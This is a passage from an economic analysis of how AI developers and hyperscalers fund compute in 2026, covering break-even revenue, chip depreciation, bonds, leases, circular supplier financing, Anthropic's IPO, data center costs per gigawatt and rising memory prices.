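Anthropic has other costs too. In the third quarter, everything except compute and the donation charges took about a third of revenue. If that share holds, two-thirds of each dollar is available for compute, so

break-even revenue = compute payments / (2/3) = 1.5 × compute payments

Anthropic would then need about $105 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027 and about $174 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

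The company's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. If it kept adding $10 billion every month, revenue for the year to September 2027 would be about $131 billion, comfortably above break-even. It could still break even by adding as little as $5.6 billion a month, which would be much slower than the tenfold annual growth of recent years.

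If sales stopped growing at $81 billion, Anthropic would lose about $16 billion in the first year and about $62 billion a year after that. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would cover the losses until about the middle of 2029, even without the money from its share sale in November. The company could make this money last longer by cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts.

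Both calculations leave out compute that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet, and a growing developer will surely order more. The first is probably too optimistic as a result, since the sales growth it assumes may require extra capacity. Both also assume that all the payments buy compute for use in the same year.

Dario Amodei described a much narrower margin for error in a podcast early in 2026. If a company planned for tenfold growth in a year and got fivefold, he said, "then you go bankrupt". A developer with $10 billion of revenue, for example, might order $60 billion of compute for the following year. Tenfold growth would bring its revenue to $100 billion, leaving about $7 billion after compute and other costs. With fivefold growth, its revenue would be $50 billion and it would lose about $27 billion. Anthropic had only $20 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, so a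 loss of that size could have bankrupted it. A company with a much larger reserve, and orders that assume slower growth, can survive a bigger forecasting mistake.

### OpenAI's less certain figures

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because the company hasn't published its accounts. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 and may list by early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Until then, outsiders have to rely on press reports and executives' statements.

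OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025, or about $1.60 for each dollar of sales, according to TechSpot's figures. Anthropic's operating loss that year was about $1.75 per dollar of sales, although the two companies may not measure losses in the same way.

AI developers' revenue figures may not be comparable. When cloud companies resell Claude, Anthropic counts the fees they keep as a cost, so its revenue includes money it never receives. A developer that subtracted these fees before reporting revenue would look smaller relative to Anthropic than it really was.

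As of November 2025, OpenAI expected its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the money coming in, to be $14 billion in 2026 and $115 billion in total through 2029, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025), a Turkish news report. It also aimed to reach $100 billion in revenue by 2027. OpenAI therefore planned to need more outside money as its sales grew, with most of the burn coming after 2026. This makes sense for a company that buys compute ahead of demand, because the faster it expects to grow, the larger next year's order is compared with this year's sales.

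OpenAI would have to double its late-2026 run rate of about $50 billion to reach that target. If it fell short, it would burn more cash unless it also cut its orders. But year-old projections in this industry are unreliable. According to the same report, Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026 and revenue of $70 billion in 2028, yet its run rate passed $80 billion in October 2026. OpenAI's cash needs could easily have changed as much, in either direction.

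### Revenue against depreciation

A developer that rents its chips can break even while the company that owns them loses money. For the industry as a whole to break even, customers must pay enough to cover the cost of the equipment as it wears out or goes out of date.

An owner doesn't count the full price of a chip as a cost in the year it buys it. It spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chip, and each year's portion is called depreciation. With equal portions,

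yearly depreciation = purchase price / years of useful life

Only money from final customers should count as revenue in this test. Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill is income for its suppliers, but it comes out of what Anthropic's customers paid, so adding it to Anthropic's revenue would count some dollars twice.

Suppose the industry buys $100 billion of chips in one year, $200 billion in the next and $400 billion in the third. In the third year it has $700 billion of chips in use. After paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, it has $150 billion of revenue left.

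| Assumed life of a chip | Depreciation in the third year | Left after depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $117 billion | +$33 billion |
| Five years | $140 billion | +$10 billion |
| Four years | $175 billion | −$25 billion |
| Three years | $233 billion | −$83 billion |

The industry makes a profit if chips last five years and a loss if they last four. The break-even life is 700 / 150, or about 4.7 years. Only the assumed chip life differs between the rows, and the chips are too new for anyone to check that assumption.

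Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI equipment and buildings is close to $1 trillion a year. If everything bought in one year lasted six years, it would add $167 billion to yearly depreciation. If it lasted three years, it would add $333 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales are running at about $131 billion a year, which wouldn't cover the yearly depreciation on one year's purchases even if everything lasted six years.

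This comparison is too pessimistic to settle the question for the whole industry. Most of the capacity probably goes to companies other than the frontier developers, and a company such as Meta may earn its money back through advertising not labeled as AI revenue. Buildings also last much longer than chips. Still, the gap is wide enough that owners need either large returns from those other uses or several more years of fast growth in AI sales.

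The disagreement about chip lifetimes is mostly about economics, since a chip can work perfectly and still not be worth running. Suppose a data center already uses all the power it can get, and its old chips bring in $1 billion a year after running costs. New chips that do three times as much work with the same power would bring in $3 billion a year. If they cost $5 billion and last five years, that is $1 billion a year for the chips, which leaves $2 billion. The owner therefore gains $1 billion a year by replacing chips that still work. If the site had power to spare, the owner would add the new chips and keep the old ones running.

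Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports assuming longer lifetimes for chips, at least for now. A developer that pays well above the usual rate for short-term capacity has few cheaper alternatives, and in such a market owners can rent out older chips. Better software also helps by getting more work out of the same machine. Anthropic says a task costs about 40 percent less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, though some of that saving came from a lower price. If prices keep falling faster than software improves, or the shortage ends, old chips will earn less and owners will retire them sooner.

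Long leases move part of this risk from the owner to the developer. Anthropic's Broadcom leases cost about $161 billion over five years, or $32 billion a year before interest. If the chips were worth running for only three of those years, Anthropic would still owe the full amount, or $54 billion for each useful year.

Fast growth also makes the depreciation test easier to pass. In the example above, the industry spends $400 billion on chips in the third year but counts only $117 billion of depreciation if chips last six years, because most of the cost falls in later years. If it kept spending $400 billion every year, annual depreciation would rise to $400 billion after five more years with a six-year chip life, or after two with a three-year life. An industry that covers its depreciation during a boom could therefore fall well short of covering it a few years later, even if its sales never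 declined.

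## Who pays for what sales do not cover?

Most of the money comes from the data center owners' older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. Lenders and shareholders provide the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capex, while their operations generated about $175 billion in cash. A year earlier, the four spent $113 billion on capex, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

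In the two-equation model of the loop, all of this counts as F, the finance added to AI revenue. Advertising revenue that Alphabet spends on chips belongs in F, just as a loan does, because it doesn't come from AI sales. The sources of F differ in how long they can last and in who loses money if AI revenue is lower than expected.

### Profits from older businesses

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying everyday bills such as wages, supplies and taxes. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow, which the company can save, pay out to shareholders or use to repay debt. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to spend its savings or raise money.

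| Company | 2025 capex | 2026 plan | 2027 guidance | Capex, Q3 2026 | Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | About $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" | $75.9 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | $91–93 billion (forecast) | $195–205 billion | To "increase significantly" | $51.4 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $64.6 billion (year to June 2025, without leases) | About $170 billion | No figure | $45.2 billion | $58.0 billion |
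| Meta | $70–72 billion (forecast) | $135–145 billion | No figure, but will "continue investing aggressively" | $34.9 billion | $32.8 billion |

The 2025 column is the least reliable. Amazon's figure is its reported operating cash flow for the year minus its reported free cash flow. The others come from a late-2025 Greek report, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025). Microsoft's figure covers a different period and leaves out leases, so its spending grew less than the table suggests.

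The 2026 figures in Meta's row come from its October results (Meta, 2026), and most of those in Alphabet's row come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). Alphabet's remark about 2027 appears in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). The annual plans for Amazon and Microsoft come from *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Microsoft's quarterly figures come from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* and IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%* (2026). Amazon's quarterly figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost from the market blog ZeroHedge.

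Cash from operations covered only 72 percent of the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the quarter. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left after capex. A single quarter can be unrepresentative, though. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, but it would have been $3.9 billion without a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. Amazon covered 56 percent of its capex in the quarter but about 80 percent over 12 months, based on annual figures from Amazon (2026).

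Microsoft still funds its own spending. It had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter and repaid $4.85 billion of debt, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 % portant le chiffre d'affaires trimestriel*. It plans about $50 billion of capital spending in the following quarter and expects positive cash flow for the full year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*.

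Some of the $175 billion in cash is already AI revenue, so older businesses contribute less than the full amount, though it is hard to say how much less. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter, and some of its income is rent from AI developers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, partly because of demand for AI infrastructure.

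AI may also change what the older businesses earn. Google's advertising revenue grew by 11 percent in the third quarter, and its managers acknowledge that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links do. If people move from search to chatbots faster than Google learns to sell advertising in them, the company will have less to spend on chips. Meta, by contrast, reports that AI is already bringing in "substantial incremental advertising revenue" through better recommendations.

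If AI revenue falls short, the hyperscalers' shareholders bear the loss on data centers funded from profits. They could otherwise have received that money as dividends or share buybacks. Nobody can demand it back, which makes profits the most stable source of finance in the loop. Amazon is counting on AWS to earn the money back. It expects the division to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double AWS's current run rate of $184 billion.

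### Bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays fixed interest and returns the principal on a set date. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). All the bonds were investment grade, meaning that rating agencies considered default unlikely.

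Borrowing picked up as free cash flow turned negative. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt and Alphabet raised $28.7 billion. Alphabet could have covered its shortfall from savings, since it ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. It presumably wants to keep that reserve for 2027, when it expects to spend much more.

LaC News24 also reports forecasts by two banks. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers' capex could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, so operations would cover 86 percent. Goldman Sachs expects the companies' debt to grow by $400 billion that year, far more than the shortfall Bank of America estimates. The difference may arise because the forecasts cover different companies, or because firms also borrow to build up cash or pay shareholders. Both banks expect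 profits to remain the larger source of funding, with debt as a supplement.

Meta's bondholders have a claim on everything the company earns, so they are fairly safe even if its AI investments don't make money. Meta had $80.9 billion of long-term debt at the end of September, which it could repay with two and a half quarters of operating cash flow if it stopped building. But stopping might be difficult. Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mostly on data centers, other AI infrastructure and computing power, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*.

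Bondholders can lose money without a default. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 5 percent interest, and investors then demand 7 percent from the same company. Nobody will pay $100 for the old bond when new ones pay more, so its price falls to about $86. The company's payments on the old bond stay the same, but its next data center costs more to finance.

There are signs of this caution. CNA reports that the price of insurance against default has risen across much of the AI industry, although Microsoft's remains the lowest among the largest technology companies. Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year, a cap that limits how far it can build ahead of its sales.

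### Leases and private credit

A technology company can also get a data center without borrowing the money itself. An investment fund sets up a separate company, which borrows, builds the data center and leases it to the technology company. The rent repays the loans. The lenders are often other funds, whose investors include insurers and pension schemes. This kind of lending, outside banks and public bond markets, is called private credit.

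US accounting rules require the tenant to show most of the rent it owes on its balance sheet once the lease begins. Rent for a site still under construction usually stays off the balance sheet, and the builder's loans can stay off it too. The tenant therefore looks less indebted than if it had borrowed to build the same site.

Meta has a $27 billion financing deal with the fund manager Blue Owl Capital, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out AI capacity, made a similar deal in October 2026. An affiliate of the fund manager Apollo will buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, which will repay about $40 billion of principal.

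The length of the lease largely determines who bears the loss. Suppose a fund puts $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of loans into a data center and leases it out for five years, during which rent repays $3 billion of the loans. If AI demand is weak when the lease ends, the tenant leaves and the site sells for only $4 billion. The lenders, still owed $6 billion, lose $2 billion, and the fund loses its $1 billion. If the lease had been long enough to repay all the loans, the tenant would have had to keep paying for a data center it no longer needed.

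Losses can also fall on a company in the middle of the chain. If Anthropic used its right to cancel its compute contract with SpaceX, SpaceX would still owe rent on any chips it had leased to serve Anthropic. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, more than three times its planned investment for 2026, according to Finance.ua. It will need outside funding for much of that spending.

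Leases also make capex figures harder to compare. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which resemble buying the building with a loan, but not operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting. One common accounting test treats a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the building's remaining useful life. Under this test, a 15-year lease is a finance lease if the company expects the building to last 15 years. If the company expects it to last 25 years, the same lease covers only 60 percent of the building's life and can count as an operating lease.

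In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of the useful life of data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, so more of its future leases will be classed as operating leases (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports that the company then forecast less capex than analysts expected, while saying its spending plans hadn't changed. Microsoft will still pay for the buildings, but the rent will reduce its operating cash flow each year instead of the total appearing as capex at the start.

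### Suppliers that fund their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in the companies that buy from them. This is called circular financing, because some of the money returns to the investor as sales. Nvidia had taken part in 121 investment rounds in 2026 by late October, compared with 13 in 2022, according to figures from the data company Dealroom published in Free Press Journal.

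In February 2026, Meta signed an agreement with Nvidia worth about $50 billion. In October, Nvidia said it would buy $3 billion of new Meta shares and that Meta would expand its use of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. Meta sold the shares through forward agreements, so it will receive the cash only when it settles them, which it intends to do by November 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Launches $35B Stock Offering, Plans Another $60B Program In 2027* (2026).

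Suppose Meta then spends the whole $3 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $3 billion of sales and gets its money back, so in effect it has swapped chips for Meta shares. If the chips cost $1 billion to make, Nvidia has paid $1 billion for shares worth $3 billion, which helps explain why such deals attract suppliers with high profit margins.

Even then, Nvidia's investment would pay for only 6 percent of the $50 billion agreement. Meta has to get the other $47 billion from advertising, lenders and other shareholders. Its operations bring in that much in less than five months, so it would probably buy most of the chips without Nvidia's help.

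AMD, Nvidia's main rival, is investing $1 billion in Meta, which has agreed to buy about $60 billion of AMD's chips. More importantly, Meta received warrants, or rights to buy shares on set terms, for roughly 10 percent of AMD. For every $100 billion that AMD is worth, those shares are worth about $10 billion, or a sixth of Meta's chip purchases, before subtracting whatever Meta pays for the shares. AMD's shareholders are in effect giving Meta a discount that doesn't appear in the price of the chips.

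Anthropic relies more on its suppliers' money. Alongside its public share sale in November 2026, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). That equals 37 percent of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes under its compute commitments in the year to September 2027, but only 3 percent of its total commitments. Suppliers' money can therefore help Anthropic through a year of heavy bills, but it can't replace revenue from customers.

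Circular deals make it easy to count the same money twice. For instance, adding Nvidia's $3 billion investment to Meta's chip purchases overstates the money going into AI by up to $3 billion. Adding developers' spending commitments to cloud companies' order books also counts the same contracts twice. Microsoft's $677 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers already includes at least $44.9 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend.

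Profits can be misleading too. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice its operating profit, mainly because its stake in Anthropic rose in value. Amazon can't buy chips with a gain on shares it hasn't sold, and free cash flow excludes it. Such gains can also reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, partly because SpaceX's share price fell.

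The real demand for AI is what people and businesses other than developers' own suppliers pay to use it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. Some of its customers are also its suppliers, but thousands are not. A developer would be in a much weaker position if it had few outside customers and its suppliers covered most of its compute bill.

If AI revenue disappoints, a supplier that invests in its customers sells fewer chips, and its shares in those customers lose value at the same time. The loss on the shares would be small for Nvidia's stake in Meta, but it could be large for a supplier with big stakes in several developers.

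### Share sales

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing owners are left with a smaller share of the company. If AI revenue is lower than expected, the shareholders bear the loss, and the company can keep the chips. This is the safest way for a developer with uncertain sales to raise money.

Four companies sold or announced about $375 billion of shares in 2026, more than the five technology companies raised from bonds in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet's offerings came to $84.75 billion, SpaceX's stock-market debut to $85.7 billion, Meta's plan to $97.5 billion and Anthropic's sale to $107.3 billion. The companies have not yet received all of this money, and SpaceX also needs money for rockets.

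Meta sold $25 billion of common stock at $625 a share and $12.5 billion of preferred shares, which pay a 6.5 percent dividend and later convert into common stock. It can also sell up to $60 billion of shares gradually at market prices, starting in early 2027. Investors asked for about five times as much common stock as Meta offered, according to Newmoney's *Meta*.

Anthropic's sale on November 18 was the largest stock-market debut on record. The company priced its shares at $83, above its target of $70 to $78, and increased the number for sale from 825 million to 980 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The exact share counts in CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) imply that about $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders. Anthropic therefore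 received about $79.4 billion from the public sale and $26 billion from the private one, for a total of about $105.4 billion before fees.

If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, it could cover its losses only until about the middle of 2029 without the new money. With the new money, it could cover them past the end of 2030, when its committed payments fall sharply. But it will probably spend much of the money on more compute.

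The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the sale price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had sold all its new shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $18 billion more. Companies usually set the price a little low to make sure investors buy all the shares, so some of this difference is a normal cost of going public.

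The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that it owes to employees and others. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers put the company's value at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in early November. Anthropic had to sell 7 percent of the company to raise $105.4 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, and would have had to sell almost 10 percent at $1.1 trillion.

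OpenAI is reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new investment. That would be 25 times its annualized revenue, compared with about 18 times for Anthropic. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI was forecasting to investors that its annualized revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers. If investors doubt such forecasts, OpenAI will have to sell a larger share of the company to buy the same amount of compute.

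### How expected sales pay for compute today

Investors fund compute years before the sales arrive because they expect a share of those sales. How much they will pay depends on the size of the expected income, how far off it is and the return they could get elsewhere. An investor who wants 10 percent a year will pay about $91 today for $100 in a year's time, because $91 growing by 10 percent comes to about $100. The general formula is

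present value = income in year t / (1 + r)^t

where r is the return that the investor demands. The value of a whole project is the sum over all the years.

Suppose a data center earns nothing for two years while a developer builds it and trains a model there. For the next five years, it earns $10 billion a year after running costs, or $50 billion in total. The table shows how much investors would put in today.

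| Return demanded | Value today |
|---|---|
| 6.5 percent | $36.6 billion |
| 10 percent | $31.3 billion |
| 15 percent | $25.3 billion |

The lowest rate is the dividend on Meta's new preferred shares. Investors would normally demand more from a company with less reliable profits.

At 6.5 percent, the developer can borrow $36.6 billion and spend it all on the data center before it has any customers. With interest, the debt grows to $41.6 billion by the end of the second year, and five payments of $10 billion then clear it. If the lender charged 10 percent on the same loan, the developer would still owe more than $10 billion after the last payment. At that rate, it could safely borrow only $31.3 billion, so it would have to build a data center about 15 percent smaller or raise the rest elsewhere.

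Expectations can matter more than interest rates. If investors still want a 6.5 percent return but now expect $8 billion a year instead of $10 billion, the project is worth $29.3 billion, a bigger drop than raising the rate to 10 percent would cause. In practice, investors who become less sure of the sales often demand a higher return as well.

Higher interest rates hurt projects with distant income the most. Raising the rate from 6.5 to 10 percent reduces the present value of $10 billion due in three years by 9 percent, from $8.3 billion to $7.5 billion. It reduces the present value of $10 billion due in ten years by 28 percent, from $5.3 billion to $3.9 billion. A developer that promises large profits in the 2030s is therefore more exposed to interest rates than a cloud company that already has tenants.

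Anthropic's valuation depends heavily on profits far in the future. A company that earns the same profit every year forever is worth that profit divided by the discount rate, r. A value of $1.5 trillion therefore requires an annual profit of $97.5 billion at a rate of 6.5 percent, or $150 billion at 10 percent. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year when it sold its shares. Its profits could start below those levels if they then kept growing, but investors are paying for a much larger business than the one that exists.

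If investors expected $97.5 billion a year from Anthropic but demanded a return of 8 percent instead of 6.5 percent, the company's value would fall to about $1.2 trillion. To raise the same $105.4 billion, it would have to sell 8.6 percent of itself instead of 7 percent, even though its customers spent as much as before.

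## How much computing power does the money buy?

A billion dollars pays for roughly 20 to 30 megawatts of AI data center. Large sites take about two years to build, so some of the money that companies raised in 2026 won't provide computing power until 2028.

### The cost of one gigawatt

Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and Amelia Michael estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. They modeled a US site that a hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia GB200 racks, which each hold 72 AI chips.

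To compare upfront costs with running costs, Epoch AI spreads the upfront costs over several years. Each year the owner has to recover about 24 percent of the price of the servers and networking, and 13 percent of the price of the building, which lasts longer. These percentages include a return for investors. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60 percent of it, or $5.1 billion, and dividing that by 0.24 gives an upfront price of about $21 billion. The same method gives rough figures for the rest:

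| Part of the site | Upfront cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including AI chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Building and power equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity, staff, upkeep and taxes | – | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year at the model's average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price would raise the site's yearly cost by only 7 percent, so an owner can afford to pay well above the usual rate to get power sooner. The lifetime of the equipment matters much more, since the yearly cost is about $13 billion if servers and networking last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

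The research firm Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion upfront, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). AI chips made up 39 percent of the total, networking 13 percent, and generators, transformers, cooling and other mechanical and electrical systems close to a third. Nvidia's gross profit alone made up about 29 percent, or $10 billion. By Bernstein's estimate, using custom chips avoids part of that margin and lowers the cost of the whole site by about 19 percent.

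Newer equipment costs more per gigawatt. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that would pay for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each.

Anthropic's orders imply a similar figure. Epoch AI found that lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for buildings that can power 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Together, that is about $45 billion per gigawatt, although the loans may not cover the full cost of the buildings.

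Some published figures for cost per gigawatt differ only because some count the power used by computing equipment and others count the data center's total power. A data center's total power capacity is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, because cooling and other systems need power too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

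### From groundbreaking to working chips

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This is the time from when builders clear the land to when the site can draw one gigawatt, so it excludes any earlier wait for permits or a grid connection. In late 2025, the times for individual sites ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for unfinished ones.

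Parts of a site can open much earlier. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days after the roof is finished for interior work, racks and network connections before operation begins. The chips arrive late in the process. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks.

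A company pays for buildings long before they earn anything, but it can put off much of its spending on chips until shortly before it uses them. Anthropic's lenders plan to release their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the server racks arrive. A delay after the chips arrive is expensive. If $24 billion of servers and networking equipment lasts five years, it loses $400 million of its value for every month it sits without power.

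A growing share of Microsoft's capital spending goes to equipment it can use soon. About 75 percent went to short-lived assets such as chips in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

### How fast compute per dollar improves

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. Most of the gain comes from new generations of chips. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but is about 200 times as powerful.

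In 2025, better chips contributed more to the growth of compute than bigger budgets did. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent. Each dollar bought 91 percent more performance, so

growth in compute bought = 1.63 × 1.91 ≈ 3.1

Buyers got about three times as much new compute for less than twice the money. This estimate uses each chip's peak speed, which real workloads rarely reach. It also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, so they look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer.

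A dollar spent on a whole data center improves more slowly than a dollar spent on chips. Suppose chips make up 40 percent of the cost. The other 60 percent pays mostly for things that depend on how much power the chips draw, such as transformers and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled, so each watt supported about 33 percent more compute. If the rest of the site improves at that rate, a unit of compute costs

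0.40 / 1.49 + 0.60 / 1.33 ≈ 0.72

times as much as a year earlier, and a dollar buys about 39 percent more.

In the two-equation model of the loop, this is the growth of p, the compute that each dollar buys. The earlier example assumed 20 percent a year, which gave long-run compute growth of 60 percent a year when β was 0.5. The model uses continuously compounded rates, so an annual increase of 39 percent corresponds to a rate of 33 percent. Using 33 percent instead of 20 percent in the example, long-run compute growth would be 86 percent a year.

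### Higher prices for memory

That figure may be too high for 2026, because the chip estimates end in 2025 and memory has since become far more expensive. AI servers need a lot of memory to hold models and the data they process. Contract prices for server DRAM, the main working memory, rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), which cites the market researcher TrendForce. Tom's Hardware reported forecasts that DRAM prices would rise another 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

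Research by RBC Capital Markets from early 2026 makes it possible to separate price from volume. RBC forecast that the largest hyperscalers would spend about $237 billion on data center memory in 2026, up from $107 billion in 2025, according to Briefly's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*. About $98 billion of the $130 billion increase came from higher prices. At 2025 prices, the same memory would have cost $139 billion. The hyperscalers were therefore buying 30 percent more memory at prices 70 percent higher:

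1.30 × 1.70 ≈ 2.2

The $130 billion was about 45 percent of the expected growth in capex, so total growth was about $289 billion. Each extra dollar of capex splits as follows:

| Use of the extra dollar | Amount |
|---|---|
| Higher memory prices | 34 cents |
| More memory | 11 cents |
| Everything else | 55 cents |

If a company doubled its capex and its extra spending followed this pattern, it would get at most 66 percent more equipment and buildings. The true figure would be lower because some of the "everything else" also rose in price.

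Company statements fit this fairly well. Microsoft said in April 2026 that higher component prices accounted for $25 billion, or 13 percent, of the $190 billion it then planned to spend, according to The Standard's *Microsoft expects strong cloud business growth, plans record capital spending*. RBC's forecast put the share for memory prices at about 16 percent. Meta raised the midpoint of its capex forecast by $10 billion and mostly blamed component costs, but Alphabet was less affected because it designs its own chips, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI’s Big Guns Have a Serious Inflation Problem* (2026). Some companies also bought early to avoid further price rises, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026), so part of the 2026 increase may be orders that would otherwise have come later.

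Analysts disagree about how much of hyperscalers' spending goes to memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the share would rise from about 8 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce forecasts 47 percent in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, and it also expects capex to grow by 50 percent in 2027. For every $100 of capex in 2026, companies would then spend $53 on everything except memory, and a year later they would spend $48 out of $150. This is hard to believe, because spending on processors, buildings and power would have to fall by 9 percent just as the hyperscalers were expanding.

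The extra memory that companies get is valuable because a chip running a model often has to wait for data from memory, even though more memory doesn't increase the number of operations the chip can perform. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

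### Physical limits

Companies can't always get more capacity by paying more. By spring 2026, memory makers had committed all of their 2026 output of NAND, the type of memory used for storage, according to an executive cited by Tom's Hardware.

AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processors and stacks of memory into a single unit. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that packaging capacity can still grow quickly, but Broadcom may have drawn on stock or taken packaging capacity that other chip designers wanted.

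The clearest delays in late 2026 involve electric power and construction. Power shortages and other problems may push 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2026 to 2027 or later, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026, builders had started work on only half of the sites due to open that year. In October, Microsoft scaled back an agreement with Nscale, which also supplies Anthropic, because of delays in getting power.

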